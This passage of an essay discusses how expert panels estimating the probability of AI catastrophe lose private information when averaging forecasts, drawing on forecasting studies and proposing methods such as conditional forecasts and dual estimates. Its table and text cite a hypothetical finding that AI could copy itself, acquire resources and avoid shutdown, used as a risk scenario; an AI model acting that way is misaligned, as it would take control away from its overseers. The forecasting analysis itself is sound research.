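Gigone and Hastie's groups estimated many students' grades from a fixed list of cues, and every student had a real grade to compare with the estimate. A panel on AI catastrophe has a single question, no agreed list of cues and no outcome yet to compare with its estimate. Even if the outcome were known, it couldn't show whether 3% or 25% was the better forecast, because it would be only one case. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that experts also have no track record of predicting artificial general intelligence, so it's hard to tell whether they are well calibrated.

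The effect is harder to measure when there is no outcome to compare the estimate with, but averaging dilutes private facts however many questions the panel answers. The assumption that members disagree mainly because they know different things may not hold for AI catastrophe.

Panellists may start from different probabilities. Suppose two people hold the same evidence, which triples the odds. If one started at 1% and the other at 40%, they will report 3% and 67%, and neither has any new facts to give the other.

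The 2023 collaboration described by Rosenberg and colleagues looks a lot like this. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31, and by the end both sides could summarise each other's best arguments well. Both sides gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The concerned group reasoned from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and the sceptics from how slowly the world usually changes.

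Reading more arguments doesn't seem to change experts' opinions much either. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field randomly assigned the experts one of four short passages. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI, used as a baseline. None of the passages changed opinions much.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) remark in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the stalemate in the 2022 tournament would be puzzling if the participants had been ideal reasoners, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought.

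If panellists know nearly the same things, averaging their forecasts loses little information. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) reports that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremizing. Its explanation is that these forecasters know a lot and work together, so each already has most of the team's information.

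So differences in knowledge probably explain little of the disagreement about AI risk, but panels can lose information even when their members agree. Averaging the estimates of the three panellists who all reported 25% lost two thirds of what each of them privately knew.

It also isn't clear that the experts know the same things. According to the detailed results of Field's survey, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. (The survey's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but this is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Experts more familiar with the idea were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, though the correlation was weak (−0.23).

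*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites this survey as showing that disagreement about AI risk comes partly from differences in exposure to safety arguments. The correlation can't show that by itself, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The reading experiment is weak evidence against the claim, because only 87 people got past that stage, divided among four passages, and a short extract from a published argument may not be new to an expert.

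A new finding could change a forecaster's estimate far more than another essay would. The median sceptic in the 2023 collaboration put the risk at 0.1%, but would have raised it to 1% if independent evaluators concluded that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Suppose all eleven sceptics had been at 0.1% and one of them privately learned something equally alarming. Her estimate would rise to 1%, but averaging the group's log odds would give only 0.12%, and the median would stay at 0.1%.

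The hardest objection to answer seems to be that people disagree about what a fact means. Some concerned participants said this finding would make them more worried, because dangerous AI would have arrived sooner than they expected. Others said it would make them less worried, because the evaluators would have caught the problem by 2030. If a fact raises one person's estimate and lowers another's, the panel has no single full-information estimate.

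Each panellist would give some probability of AI catastrophe if she knew everything her colleagues know. The difference between that probability and her present estimate shows how far the evidence she lacks would move it. A panel could therefore look for missing information without first agreeing on whose interpretation is right.

### What a panel could do

The easiest step is to record everyone's estimate and reasons before any discussion. Gigone and Hastie could separate the effects of averaging and discussion only because they had their members' private estimates. The panel should also ask for reasons whenever someone changes their estimate. In the 2023 collaboration, six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of the six said they did so because of the growing response from policymakers and the public. Without those explanations, the organisers could easily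 have attributed these changes to the discussion instead of to news that everyone had read.

Panellists could also list the main facts behind their estimates and mark those they think others lack. Experiments on announced expertise suggest that groups make better use of such facts when they know who holds them. A member with confidential information can't list it, but she could give two probabilities, one based on public evidence alone and one based on everything she knows. The panellists in the opening example would each answer 10% and 25%. The organisers could calculate 75% from those answers without learning any secrets, provided that the facts were independent. They would still need to check that the three panellists weren't relying on the same secret, perhaps by asking one trusted person to compare what each of them knows.

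No one seems to have tested this method on a real panel. People may also find it hard to say what they would believe if they didn't know something they know.

Peer predictions can help when members can't or won't list their evidence. Palley and Soll's experiments support using them for questions about coins and grocery prices, but the method is less promising for AI catastrophe. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk in the 2022 tournament overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. On a panel, that mistake would raise the average peer prediction, and pivoting would then lower the panel's estimate for no good reason.

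Using peer predictions to decide whom to question would be safer. A panellist who gives 25% and expects everyone else to give 10% may know something the others don't, and the organisers can ask her about it.

A panel can find out how much particular facts would matter by asking for conditional forecasts, as Rosenberg and colleagues did. They asked participants for their probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if a certain event happened by 2030, and calculated the probability if it didn't. The ratio of the odds in the two cases is a kind of cue weight. The table gives some of their results, with the ratios added. The names are the aliases they gave participants.

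| Forecaster | Event by 2030 | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1.0% | 0.1% | 10 |
| Blake, a sceptic | The same | 0.22% | 0.196% | 1.1 |
| Yael, concerned | The same | 30.5% | 19.4% | 1.8 |
| Riley, concerned | At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 15% | 33.8% | 0.35 |
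| Claire, a sceptic | The same | 0.0000001% | 0.0000001% | 1 |

The weights differ greatly even among the sceptics. Riley would also treat the researchers' change of mind as strong evidence, while Claire and most of the other sceptics who answered that question would ignore it.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked about one event at a time, so their results don't show whether two alarming findings together would raise an estimate more than one would. A panel needs to know this to choose between averaging and adding. Hypothetical scenarios could test it. Five facts that can each be true or false make 32 scenarios. If a panellist estimated the risk in each, a regression on her log odds would give a weight for each fact and could show which facts overlap.

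The workload is realistic, since participants in the 2023 collaboration answered 33 quick questions, spending about ten minutes on each. The weights, combined with the list of who knew what, would suggest how far each member's estimate would move if she had everyone's evidence. They would still describe only how she judges imaginary futures, and nobody could check whether they were right.

Most panels will want to publish a single number whatever its faults, and Karger makes a reasonable case for doing so in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He argues that policy debates already depend on unstated assumptions about the size of these risks, and that it's better to state them openly.

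A panel that reports a single probability should also publish the full range of answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that when LEAP asked whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of the experts gave it an 81% chance and another quarter gave it 30%. A median alone would have hidden this disagreement. The full range also lets readers see how far one extreme answer can move the result. At the start of the 2023 collaboration, one of the 22 participants put the risk at 0.0000001%. If that person had said 0.1% instead, the plain average would have risen by less than 0.005 percentage points, but the odds from averaging log odds would have nearly doubled.

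The range of answers shows how much panellists disagree, but not whether averaging has lost evidence. The panel in the opening example would publish three identical answers of 25%. If it also published the 10% that its members would have given on public evidence alone, readers could see that private evidence had raised all three answers.

Lohn recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is. An expert who gives 25% may believe she has nearly all the relevant evidence, or she may have hardly any and think that the little she has points three to one against a catastrophe. In the second case, she would probably change her estimate much more if a colleague told her something new. Lohn admits that experts have had less practice with these questions than with probabilities, so their answers may be less accurate.
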